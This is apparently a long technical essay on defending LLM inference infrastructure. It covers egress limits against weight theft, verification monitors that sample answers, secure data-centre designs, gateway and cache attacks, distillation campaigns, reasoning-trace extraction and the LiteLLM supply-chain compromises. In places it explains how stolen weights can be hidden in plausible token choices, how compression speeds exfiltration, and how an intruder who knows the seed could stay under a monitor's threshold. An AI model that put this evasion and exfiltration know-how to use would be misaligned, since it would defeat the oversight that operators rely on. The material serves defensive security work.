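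Two tenants should not use one accelerator at the same time if either has weights worth protecting. Gu and colleagues cite research that found leaks through shared caches and flaws in the partitions NVIDIA uses to divide a GPU. The confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe avoid this problem by assigning only whole GPUs to a virtual machine. Tenants can use the same accelerator one after the other if the GPU wipes its memory in between. Confidential mode does this on reset. Without it, the operator should test the wipe by leaving a known pattern in memory and searching for it from the next tenant's account.

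Sharing a server is riskier than using a dedicated one, even if each tenant has their own GPUs. Sharing is defensible against software attacks with confidential mode and, on Blackwell or Rubin, encrypted NVLink, although timing can still leak information. Without confidential mode, another tenant who escapes from a container or virtual machine may be able to read the weights. On Hopper, the multi-GPU mode assigns all eight GPUs to the same virtual machine, so no other tenant has a GPU on that server's NVLink.

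Tenants can share the network between servers if the operator encrypts the traffic and prevents other tenants from reaching the workers' memory. Otherwise, the serving machines need their own network.

For the largest models, dedicated servers cost little extra because one copy fills at least a whole server. Operators are more tempted to share hardware when serving small models that leave most of a GPU idle. They can use the idle capacity for more models from the same owner, provided that only the owner's approved code runs there.

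## Limiting what can leave the machines that hold weights

Confidential hardware protects the model server from the rest of the machine, but it doesn't restrict the server itself. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that software inside a TEE can send all its data to another computer without breaking the encryption. An intruder who takes over a weight holder, perhaps through a parsing flaw, gets both the plaintext weights and the holder's network connections. Weights are unusually large for a secret, so limiting the bandwidth of those connections can give the operator days or months to notice the theft.

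### How long a theft takes

The 405-billion-weight model in vLLM's documentation takes up 810 GB. A 100-gigabit network link carries 12.5 GB per second, so a thief could copy the model in about 65 seconds. If outbound traffic were limited to 1 MB per second, the copy would take a little over nine days.

An operator can block most outbound traffic from the machines that hold the weights, but those machines must still send out answers. If the vocabulary has about 131,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ = 131,072. A host that emits 10,000 tokens per second can therefore send at most about 21 kB per second. If an intruder replaced every answer with pieces of the weights, stealing about 800 GB of weights would take about 440 days from one host, or 4.4 days from 100 such hosts.

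These times are optimistic for the thief. The gateway returns each answer only to the account that asked for it, so the thief's own accounts would have to request everything the hosts generate. The 810 GB would fill about 381 billion tokens, which would cost $1.9 million at $5 per million tokens. Answers filled with weight data would also be gibberish. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a method that hides data in plausible text by choosing between tokens that the model rates almost equally, and it carried only 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token.

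Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate the duration of such a theft in days. Written with c as the factor by which compression shrinks the model, their estimate is

T = M / (c × E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the operator has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. With p = 1%, a 440-day theft succeeds about 1.2% of the time.

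Compression could make the weights much faster to leak. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can take damaged weights and repair them later. Brown and colleagues compressed the small open model Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per weight, then fine-tuned it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by only 1.6%. At 1.15 bits per weight, the 810 GB model would shrink to 58 GB. One host could leak that in 32 days, and with p = 1% the thief would succeed 73% of the time.

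The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-weight version, compressed to 1.52 bits per weight and repaired with far less data, scored 48.5% on an exam where guessing gives 25%. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, not on a test of a repaired model. It still seems prudent to plan for the 14-fold reduction.

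If a company has adapted a public model, a thief can download the original and needs to steal only the changes to the weights. A 1 GB file of changes would take 13 hours to leave one host.

Outputs richer than plain text can carry more data out of the machines that hold the weights. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists probabilities and embeddings among the outputs that may need stricter limits than ordinary text. If a service returns 20 probabilities of 32 bits each with every token, it can send 657 bits per token instead of 17. An embedding of 4,096 four-byte numbers can hold as much data as 7,700 tokens, and a 1 MB image can hold as much as 470,000.

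| Exit | Rate | 810 GB | Compressed to 58 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-gigabit link | 12.5 GB/s | 65 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Link limited to 1 MB/s | 1 MB/s | 9.4 days | 16 hours |
| One host, tokens only | 21 kB/s | 440 days | 32 days |
| One host, tokens and 20 probabilities | 821 kB/s | 11 days | 20 hours |
| 100 hosts, tokens only | 2.1 MB/s | 4.4 days | 8 hours |
| 100 hosts, plausible text at 0.18 bits per token | 23 kB/s | 410 days | 29 days |

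Limiting the volume of output does not protect small secrets. A 256-bit decryption key can be hidden in about 1,400 tokens of plausible text, which is one long answer. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from storage would need only that answer to decrypt them. The loader should therefore erase the key from memory as soon as it has decrypted the weights.

### Narrowing the exits

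A host that holds weights should have no general route to other networks, even for name lookups, because data can be hidden in the names being looked up. Cloud storage needs particular care because the service from which a host reads its weights usually accepts uploads too, which might include uploads to a thief's own bucket. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a control that blocks writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. The company also runs automatic tests to check that machines can't reach those they should be isolated from.

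Answers should leave through a single relay on a separate machine. The relay should accept only token IDs in a fixed format and build the user's response from them. Otherwise, the data wrapped around each token may carry more hidden information than the token itself. If the host wraps each streamed token in 200 bytes of JSON, it sends 2 MB per second instead of 21 kB, and the 440 days needed to send out the weights fall to less than five. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device that also removes signals hidden in timing and protocol headers.

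Gloria Z notes that a cable's bandwidth limits how fast data can be stolen, even if the security protocols fail. A 256-kilobit link would be wide enough for one host's 10,000 tokens per second, but sending 810 GB over it would take at least 293 days.

If software enforces the limit, the counter has to be outside the host. Das warns that an attacker could otherwise reset it by restoring an old snapshot of the virtual machine. The operator also needs a limit for the whole fleet, since 100 hosts can each stay within their own limit and together still leak the model in days. Alarms should compare the bytes leaving the relay with the tokens the gateway has billed. On a high-bandwidth exit, the alarm has to cut the connection automatically, because nobody can investigate in 65 seconds.

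All these measures fail if data can leave the machines by another route. Das mentions debuggers, telemetry, storage and direct memory access by other devices as possible routes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which is about monitoring compliance with AI treaties, similarly concludes that devices tapping a network must intercept all or nearly all of its traffic.

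In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it applied to Claude Opus 4. The controls limit how fast data can leave the environments that contain weights, and the company can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. In the accompanying report, Anthropic calls this control more experimental than the others, gives no rates, and says it was still reducing exceptions and bypasses across its controls. To introduce the limits, Anthropic also had to find out where data was leaving its systems, which may have been as useful as the limits themselves.

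Anthropic still listed its controls on outbound data in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten listed controls, so outsiders can't tell how well the outbound data controls work.

### Checking that the answers are the model's own

A fleet-wide limit on output can't be lower than what customers use. To make stealing 58 GB take 30 days, an operator would have to hold the whole fleet to about 22 kB per second, roughly the output of one host. A busy service therefore needs a way to reduce how much stolen data each answer can carry.

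Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the answers against a trusted copy of the model:

1. The API server logs each prompt and answer, the model version, and the seed, a number that determines all the random choices in an answer.
2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It runs the model on each prompt and answer together and compares every token with the one that the seed prescribes.
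4. The security team investigates suspicious differences.

Step 3 needs only a prefill pass because the answer is already known, so it costs much less than generating the answer again. The seed fixes a random number gᵢ for each possible token i. With the model's score lᵢ and a temperature setting T, the prescribed token is the one with the highest value of

lᵢ / T + gᵢ

An intruder has some freedom to choose tokens only because computers don't always do this calculation identically. Accelerators add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding, and two nearly tied tokens can swap places. About 2% of tokens in the experiments could change this way. An intruder who chose between two tokens at each of these points could send about 0.02 bits per token.

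For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues bounded the leak at less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, with few false alarms. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model from a service with heavy traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one day. Compressing the weights 14-fold would cut this to about two weeks.

The bound assumes that the log is tamper-proof, that nobody can predict which answers the server will check, and that the intruder has no other channel, such as the timing of responses. The verification server also holds a full copy of the weights, so it belongs inside the weight boundary, and its outbound traffic needs limits at least as strict as those on the hosts it checks.

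Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many answers, which matters because a patient thief can leave very little in each one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues keep a running score that starts at 1. After each response, they multiply it by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ is a stake based on earlier responses. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as suspicious, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and serving software stay as they were during calibration.

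The tests covered four models. The monitor caught every simulated theft by an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 responses. The 2025 rule, set to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token, missed all of these thefts and raised false alarms on all the honest traffic in that test. That setting is a harsh way to apply the rule, and its designers had left the alarm policy to the operator.

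An intruder who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where mismatches also occur in normal operation. On one model, the monitor detected all such thefts at 0.026 bits per token. On a second, mixture-of-experts model, it detected none within 250 responses at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, 100 hosts would leak the compressed model in about six months. A busy host produces 250 responses in a few seconds, so a longer test might detect more thefts, unless the intruder stays within the normal rate of mismatches.

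Anthropic, which employs a co-author of both papers, reports in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it has a working prototype of such verification on its production systems. It also signs all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault so far.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

A more drastic approach is to design the whole data center to limit what can leave it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models against the most capable states, a level of security (SL5) that RAND judged out of reach in 2024.

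The design divides the facility into strictly separated partitions, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the others. Data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction, connect the partitions. One example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. New weights can enter through an inbound diode without creating a route out. Answers still need an outbound link, and the earlier calculation of tokens and days applies to that link.

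Messages between partitions follow formally verified protocols, meaning the designers prove mathematically that the protocols have the required properties. Such proofs are practical only for small systems, so RAND wants minimal, single-purpose components, with formal methods applied down to the circuits.

RAND's design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which RAND acknowledges make it unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says they can be built today with proven technology, but its next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the cost and the difficulty of running one are still uncertain.

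Fixed software seems the hardest of these restrictions to live with. Upgrading was the only acceptable remedy for vLLM's video flaw, so a facility that can't change its software quickly would have had to switch off video. A much smaller program should need fewer urgent repairs, but it would also support fewer models and features.

In May 2026, Anthropic published doubts that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they slow down work, and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future".

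### What operations need to send out

Engineers running a service constantly find reasons to loosen the limits on what can leave the machines. When a server crashes, for example, they need to find out why, usually quickly.

| Need | Exit it opens | Narrower alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Free text of any length | Fixed message codes; full logs stay inside |
| Metrics | A steady stream from every host | A short list of numbers at long intervals |
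| Crash dumps | A copy of memory, possibly with weights in it | Send out only an error code; analyse the dump inside |
| Model and software updates | A connection to storage that may also accept uploads | Delivery through an inbound-only link |
| Remote debugging | An interactive session that can display or copy memory | Reproduce the fault on a test machine with dummy weights |

Weights can also leave through metrics. If each of 100 hosts reports 200 four-byte numbers every second, together they send 80 kB per second, enough to transfer the compressed model in 8.4 days. Reporting once a minute extends that to about 500 days. Metrics should therefore count towards the same fleet-wide limit as answers.

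Remote debugging is harder to replace because some faults appear only with the real weights under real traffic. An engineer may then have to work inside the facility, with a second person present, and take out only notes. Operators who find that too slow will probably keep an emergency connection. They should physically unplug it when it is not in use. While it is open, the host it reaches should serve no customers and hold no more of the model than diagnosing the fault requires.

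## What an attacker gains from components that see only tokens

After answers leave the machines that hold the weights, they pass through components that operators usually guard less strictly. An attacker who controls one of these components doesn't get a copy of the model, but can take users' data or change how the service behaves.

| Component | What an attacker can take | What an attacker can change | Out of reach, besides the model's weights |
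|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Prompts, system prompts and answers as they pass; customers' API keys | Requests, answers, usage limits | Old conversations, unless it stores them |
| Router | Load figures; prompts, if it matches them against cached text | Which model or machine answers | Usually customers' keys |
| Safety filter | The text it checks, sometimes with hidden reasoning; its rules | What the service blocks | Customers' keys |
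| Cache | Recent prompts; in some designs, whole answers | Later answers, if the attacker can write to it | Usually customers' names |
| Log store | Months of prompts and answers | The record of the break-in | Live requests |
| Billing | Who used which model, when and how much | Bills and quotas | The text of conversations |

A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer puts before users' messages to turn a general model into a product. Zhou and colleagues note that developers increasingly treat these prompts as intellectual property. An attacker at the gateway can copy the prompts or change them before they reach the model server, which will process the altered request like any other.

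Stolen logs can reveal more than users meant to disclose. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred a writer's location or income from ordinary text with high accuracy, and far more cheaply than human analysts. A stolen cache can also reveal prompts. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, attacks on unprotected intermediate data recovered over 97.5% of the tokens, though Talaria's masking reduced the recovery rate to 1.34% on average.

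An attacker who switches off the safety filter for one account can ask for help that the provider would normally block, and only the refusals trained into the model remain as a safeguard. If the model has dangerous capabilities, this access may be nearly as useful as the weights while it lasts, but the operator can end it.

An attacker who controls the router can send requests for an expensive model to a cheap one, and customers have few ways to notice. Zhou and colleagues describe a statistical test that compares a service's answers with samples from the published weights. With about ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change. For closed models, customers can only compare new answers with older ones.

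Bills are hard for customers to check because they include hidden tokens as well as answer tokens, and reasoning models often produce more than ten times as many hidden tokens. An outside attacker would probably rather lower a bill than raise one. *GhostCompact* (Becker, 2026) describes an accounting bug in OpenAI's API that made its best models nearly free to use. An operator can look for such errors by comparing bills with the model servers' own token counts.

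### What outputs reveal about the weights

A language model's last step turns an internal vector h, with d numbers, into a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

The matrix W, the model's final layer, has V rows and d columns. V is normally much larger than d, so the score vectors are V numbers long but vary in only d independent directions. Suppose someone collects more than d of them as the columns of a matrix Z = WH. The rank of Z reveals d, the model's width. Factoring Z gives W up to an unknown invertible d-by-d matrix G, because

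WH = (WG)(G⁻¹H)

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the final layer of production models at OpenAI. The API returned log-probabilities, which differ from the scores only by a constant for each vector. It listed only the most likely tokens, but customers could push any token onto the list by adding a bias to its score. According to Zhou and colleagues, recovering the layer cost less than $20, and doing the same for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo was estimated to cost under $2,000. Providers then restricted both log-probabilities and the bias feature.

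The stolen layer is a small part of a large model. In a model with 405 billion weights, a vocabulary size V of 128,000 and a hidden dimension d of 16,384, the layer contains about 2.1 billion weights, or 0.5% of the total. The method doesn't extend to earlier layers, because nonlinear functions come between them and the output.

However, the restrictions apply to the public interface. If a gateway can ask the model server for the full list of scores, an attacker who controls the gateway gets one vector of scores with each token. In the same example, slightly more than 16,384 tokens of output, about 12,000 words, would be enough to recover the layer.

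Ordinary text reveals much less about the weights, though it can identify the model. Zhou and colleagues cite a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. An attacker who knows the version can choose an attack that works on it.

### Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Someone who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on answers collected from a better one. The technique is common and legitimate, but most providers forbid customers from using it to build rival models.

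In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) states that the six companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, starting in late 2024 or earlier. They allegedly used proxies to get around geographic restrictions, aggregators that hide details about the user, and premium subscriptions shared among teams of developers, with software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

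Some details of the advisory are doubtful. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

How much a student gains is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues cite Gudibande and colleagues, who found that imitation mostly copies style and rarely knowledge or capability. The agencies, by contrast, say that distillation considerably shortens development and reduces its cost. Both may be true, since collectors now also try to get the model's reasoning, which could teach a student more than finished answers do.

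An attacker who compromised the gateway would escape most of the limits on an ordinary customer. The agencies advise providers to look for accounts that use more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and unusually high throughput. An attacker who copies other people's traffic at the gateway produces none of these signs, because every request comes from a genuine customer. The agencies also advise subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, but that doesn't help here because the provider would have to alter everyone's answers.

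If a gateway serves 100 hosts that each generate 10,000 tokens per second, about 86 billion tokens pass through it every day, or about 350 GB of text at roughly four bytes per token. An operator could notice an attacker sending out a copy of this text if the gateway is allowed to send data only to customers and a few internal services.

Copied traffic contains whatever customers asked, so it may be poor material for teaching a model a particular skill. An attacker who has also stolen customers' API keys can choose the questions and spread them over many established accounts. The provider might still notice a change in those customers' usage, but would have to distinguish it from normal growth.

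### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long reasoning trace to work through a problem before they answer. Providers often withhold the trace or show only a summary. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on exact traces did better on coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries.

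Two incidents in 2026 show that attackers can get traces without breaking into any component. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July. Its operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to make the models reproduce protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

In October, the security company Xint disclosed a flaw in compaction, a feature that shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The flaw exposed raw reasoning traces that OpenAI normally withholds from API users (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). Xint's own account, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026), says that the technique allowed large-scale distillation of leading models. The researchers could move traces from one model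 to another, which *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) says could have made distillation cheaper. A trace that can move between models stays secret only if none of them can be tricked into printing it.

OpenAI has since tied each trace to the messages before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed. Classifiers also check the arguments a model sends to outside tools, since a model could copy its reasoning into them. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, presents such safeguards as part of a defence that also includes model training, detection and enforcement. In an internal test of attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts, the success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. At 0.2%, a million attempts would still yield about 2,000 traces,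 though the failures should make such a campaign easy to notice.

O'Shei objects that users pay for these tokens and need them in order to notice when an autonomous agent goes wrong. The provider has to weigh this loss to users against the harm from distillation.

Safeguards in the public API don't stop an attacker from copying a model's reasoning traces at a point where they are still readable. If the gateway removes the traces from each response, an attacker at the gateway can copy them first. Removing or encrypting them at the relay next to the model servers is safer, because the gateway, the log store and billing then never receive readable reasoning. Any safety filter that checks the reasoning would then also have to run on the protected side of the relay.

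### Leaks between customers

Customers can sometimes learn about one another's conversations without compromising any part of the system. When two prompts begin with the same text, a server can reuse the KV cache for the shared part, and the answer starts sooner. An attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and measure the delay. A fast response suggests that the guess is right, and the attacker then guesses the next token.

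Guessing n tokens one at a time from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most n × V attempts, instead of up to Vⁿ for the whole text at once. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 20-token secret needs at most 2.56 million attempts, and far fewer if the attacker tries likely words first. Caches that match text only in blocks of several tokens make this harder, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once.

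Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of 17 commercial API providers in the second half of 2024. It detected prompt caching at eight of them, and seven of the eight shared the cache across users. The auditors also used timing to infer the architecture type of one of OpenAI's embedding models.

Giving every customer a separate cache stops the leak between them but loses much of the speed caching provides. SafeKV, a research system, shares cache entries only for text it judges harmless. It blocked more than 94% of timing attacks on average, with up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. Its protection depends on recognising sensitive text, so separate caches seem the better choice for customers with confidential documents. Those customers can still share the cache entries for a system prompt that is already public.

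The sizes of encrypted packets can also leak text. Many services stream an answer as the model generates it, with one token in each packet. Encryption hides the token but not its length, so someone watching the network sees the sequence of token lengths. Weiss and colleagues trained a model to turn such sequences back into text. Zhou and colleagues report that the model reconstructed 29% of the responses in traffic from commercial assistants and inferred the topic of 55%.

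An operator can pad every packet to the same size or send several tokens together. At 50 tokens per second, sending tokens in groups of five would delay text by at most about a tenth of a second. Padding hides the length of each token but not the number of tokens or their timing, so an observer might still guess the kind of request. The gateway must add the padding before it encrypts the answer.

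### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, uses Wiz's data to report that about a third of cloud environments contain it. Most organisations use it to call other companies' models, so it often holds valuable API keys but no weights.

In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They had obtained the project's publishing token through a compromised security scanner, and their code ran when a program loaded the package, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). The code stole cloud credentials, SSH keys for remote login and Kubernetes secrets. Engineers noticed the malware because a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crash machines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just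 Handed Over Your Root Keys*.

Five months later, security companies were still assessing the damage. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports estimates that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build and deployment pipelines. The researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some stolen keys still worked, although the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them.

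Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces a second compromise to a configuration file that someone at LiteLLM published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get a GitHub token with owner rights over all of LiteLLM's code, then stole two engineers' tokens.

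LiteLLM normally requires a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week, it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could make a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, so requiring a second person gave no protection. Wang adds that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October and stayed there for less than two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads, though this figure doesn't measure the number of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS logins gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote.

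This time, the malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* notes that the malware also took the provider keys that LiteLLM stores. Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) describes how, on cloud machines, it requested the credentials of the machine's own account from the metadata service.

For a company that hosts its own model, stolen machine credentials could matter more than stolen API keys. A thief can get from the gateway to the weights if the gateway's cloud account can read the weight bucket, or if its Kubernetes token can create pods in the serving namespace. The thief can also reach the weights if a build machine or a model server image includes LiteLLM for convenience.

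### Tests for a component that is supposed to see only tokens

These incidents are a good reason to test a component's classification from the component itself. The test for a parsing container also works for a gateway. A reviewer logs in to the gateway and confirms that the model server answers only generation requests and rejects requests for profilers, memory dumps and other debugging pages.

An attacker whose direct connection is blocked may still get through if the gateway can forward the request. Administrators of a LiteLLM gateway can create pass-through routes to any address, and Shriki used this feature to show how an attacker could get credentials from the metadata service. LiteLLM's maintainers do not consider this a vulnerability and have not changed it. A reviewer should therefore repeat the test through the gateway's own features, including its routes and connections to tools.

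The reviewer should also test whether any cloud or cluster account that the component uses can access the weight storage or the key service, or create pods. Rights that come from a shared service account are easy to miss, because the gateway may never use the ones granted for another program.

Raw model outputs need a separate test, in which the reviewer requests the full list of token probabilities, embeddings and internal vectors from the model server. If the server returns more than the public API does, a component that receives its outputs may be able to reconstruct part of the model, and belongs inside the trust boundary for at least the final layer. A relay that passes on only token IDs usually prevents this.

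If any test succeeds, the component is weight-capable until the operator closes the path.

### The lesser prize and the likelier target

Some security teams treat token-only components as a secondary concern. An operator can cancel stolen keys, repair a filter and correct bills, but can't recall stolen weights. For a developer who mainly fears that a dangerous model will spread beyond anyone's control, this is a strong argument for protecting the weights first.

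Attackers already target gateways, and many are easy to enter. Shriki scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted the default master key or required no login. On those servers, anyone could submit Python code as a custom safety filter, and the gateway would run it with administrator rights. Separately, the part of LiteLLM that connects models to tools accepted any made-up login token. Attackers exploited this flaw on honeypots, decoy servers that Wiz set up to record attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) also reports credential theft and cryptocurrency mining on these honeypots.

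Criminals can use stolen model access immediately to run AI services at the victim's expense. Wang found that after the attackers entered LiteLLM's internal systems, they mainly looked for keys to model providers. Using stolen weights, by contrast, requires a lot of hardware and some expertise.

Most of this evidence comes from gateways that customers run. AI developers' own gateways are probably better defended. A state agency that wanted weights would also try to avoid the conspicuous activity that honeypots record. Still, the token-only components seem the more likely target for ordinary criminals, and users can't make a leaked conversation private again.

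Operators can protect the weights first without neglecting user data, because several useful measures take little effort. API keys that expire within hours would have been worth much less to the thieves in the March attack. Keeping prompts in the log store for 30 days instead of a year leaves an intruder about a twelfth as much text to steal.

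## Dividing trust when the model runs in someone else's cloud

Many developers serve their models on machines that another company owns. That company's staff run the hypervisor and the network, and sometimes the gateway and the model server, so the developer can't test or repair every component in the weight graph. The developer and the customers who send prompts have to rely on the other company's hardware, software or promises.

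### Three ways to host a model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two services a cloud provider can offer a model's developer. The provider can rent virtual machines and accelerators to the developer, who runs its own serving stack on them, or it can run the model itself and sell the answers. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI, which Anthropic now lists as Google Cloud's Agent Platform, are of the second kind. In a third arrangement, the developer ships an encrypted model to a customer, who runs it on machines the customer controls.

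| | Developer rents machines | Cloud runs the model | Encrypted model on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds plaintext weights | The developer's virtual machines | The cloud, in its own account | An attested virtual machine on the customer's hardware |
| Who controls the key policy | The developer, though the cloud can use the key if it runs the KMS | Normally the cloud | The developer writes it and a key-release service enforces it |
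| Who sees tokens | The developer, and the cloud's load balancer if it ends the encryption | The cloud's software, and sometimes its reviewers | The customer's applications and the attested virtual machine |
| Who patches the server | The developer; the cloud patches the hypervisor and firmware | The cloud | The developer builds new images; the customer's operator installs them |
| Who can inspect a failure | The developer inside its virtual machines, the cloud beneath them | The cloud | Neither side alone |

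Renting machines leaves the developer with the most control, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud's administrators may be able to shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a service without logging in to it. The two companies suggest keeping the cloud's agents out of the virtual machines. A developer can also shut out its own staff. For highly sensitive data, AWS suggests in *Isolate data from your own operators* that customers build a custom attestable image their own operators can't access.

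A product's name doesn't always show which arrangement it uses, so a buyer has to ask about each platform separately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that "Claude Platform on AWS" works like Anthropic's own API, with Anthropic handling any data it retains. Retained data stays in AWS for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and in Google Cloud for Claude on Google's platform. Anthropic explains how to configure retention for Microsoft Foundry but not where the data stays.

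### What AWS promises

AWS runs its virtual machines on Nitro, which combines custom cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read a virtual machine's memory. Staff maintain the hosts through a limited set of logged commands that give no access to customer data.

This protects a customer's virtual machine from AWS. On Bedrock, however, AWS is the customer, and someone who can log in to a virtual machine doesn't need to break the hypervisor beneath it. AWS therefore needed further measures for Mantle, Bedrock's inference engine. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that Mantle has no remote login tools or serial consoles, and that AWS must sign every software update before deployment. The services that handle weights and prompts also use Nitro's attestation. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported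 by Amazon Bedrock*, all Bedrock models run on Mantle.

AWS uses account permissions to keep model makers away from customer data. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes a separate deployment account for each model maker, which the maker can't access. Anthropic can't use the account for Claude to read prompts sent to the model on Bedrock, but it also can't check for itself who has accessed the weights there.

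AWS approves Mantle's software, runs the hypervisor that signs the attestation, and owns the account that holds the weights. Attestation can still stop a rogue employee or an intruder from running unapproved code, but it can't protect the model maker from AWS as a company.

AWS staff can't log in to the engine, but for some models they may read a stored copy of what passed through it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes "zero operator access" as subject to rules for particular models. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifier flags. AWS's *Data retention* adds Fable 5.2 to the list and describes human review as possible for any request. Customers should plan for this broader policy unless AWS has exempted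 them.

### Hardware, software policy and contract

In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, AWS engineer Wilson (2026) divides the limits on operator access into hardware, software, contractual and audit-log layers. The same division is useful for the whole service because the layers fail in different ways.

| Promise | What enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Other virtual machines can't read the weights | Processor hardware and the hypervisor | A flaw in either |
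| AWS staff can't log in to hosts or to Mantle | Software: AWS installs no login tools, and Nitro's security chip guards the firmware | AWS signs software that includes a login tool |
| Only approved code gets the weights | Signed measurements, compared with a policy | Whoever owns the policy approves other code |
| Model makers can't enter the deployment account | Software policy: account permissions | An administrator grants access |
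| Model makers don't receive prompts | Software policy and contract | AWS changes the service or its terms |
| AWS will keep its staff out in future | Contract: the AWS Service Terms | A breach, new terms or a legal order |

Only the first row depends mostly on hardware and isolation code. In the other rows, AWS could change the arrangement without changing the hardware. The contract discourages this and gives a customer a legal claim if it happens, but damages can't undo the theft of weights.

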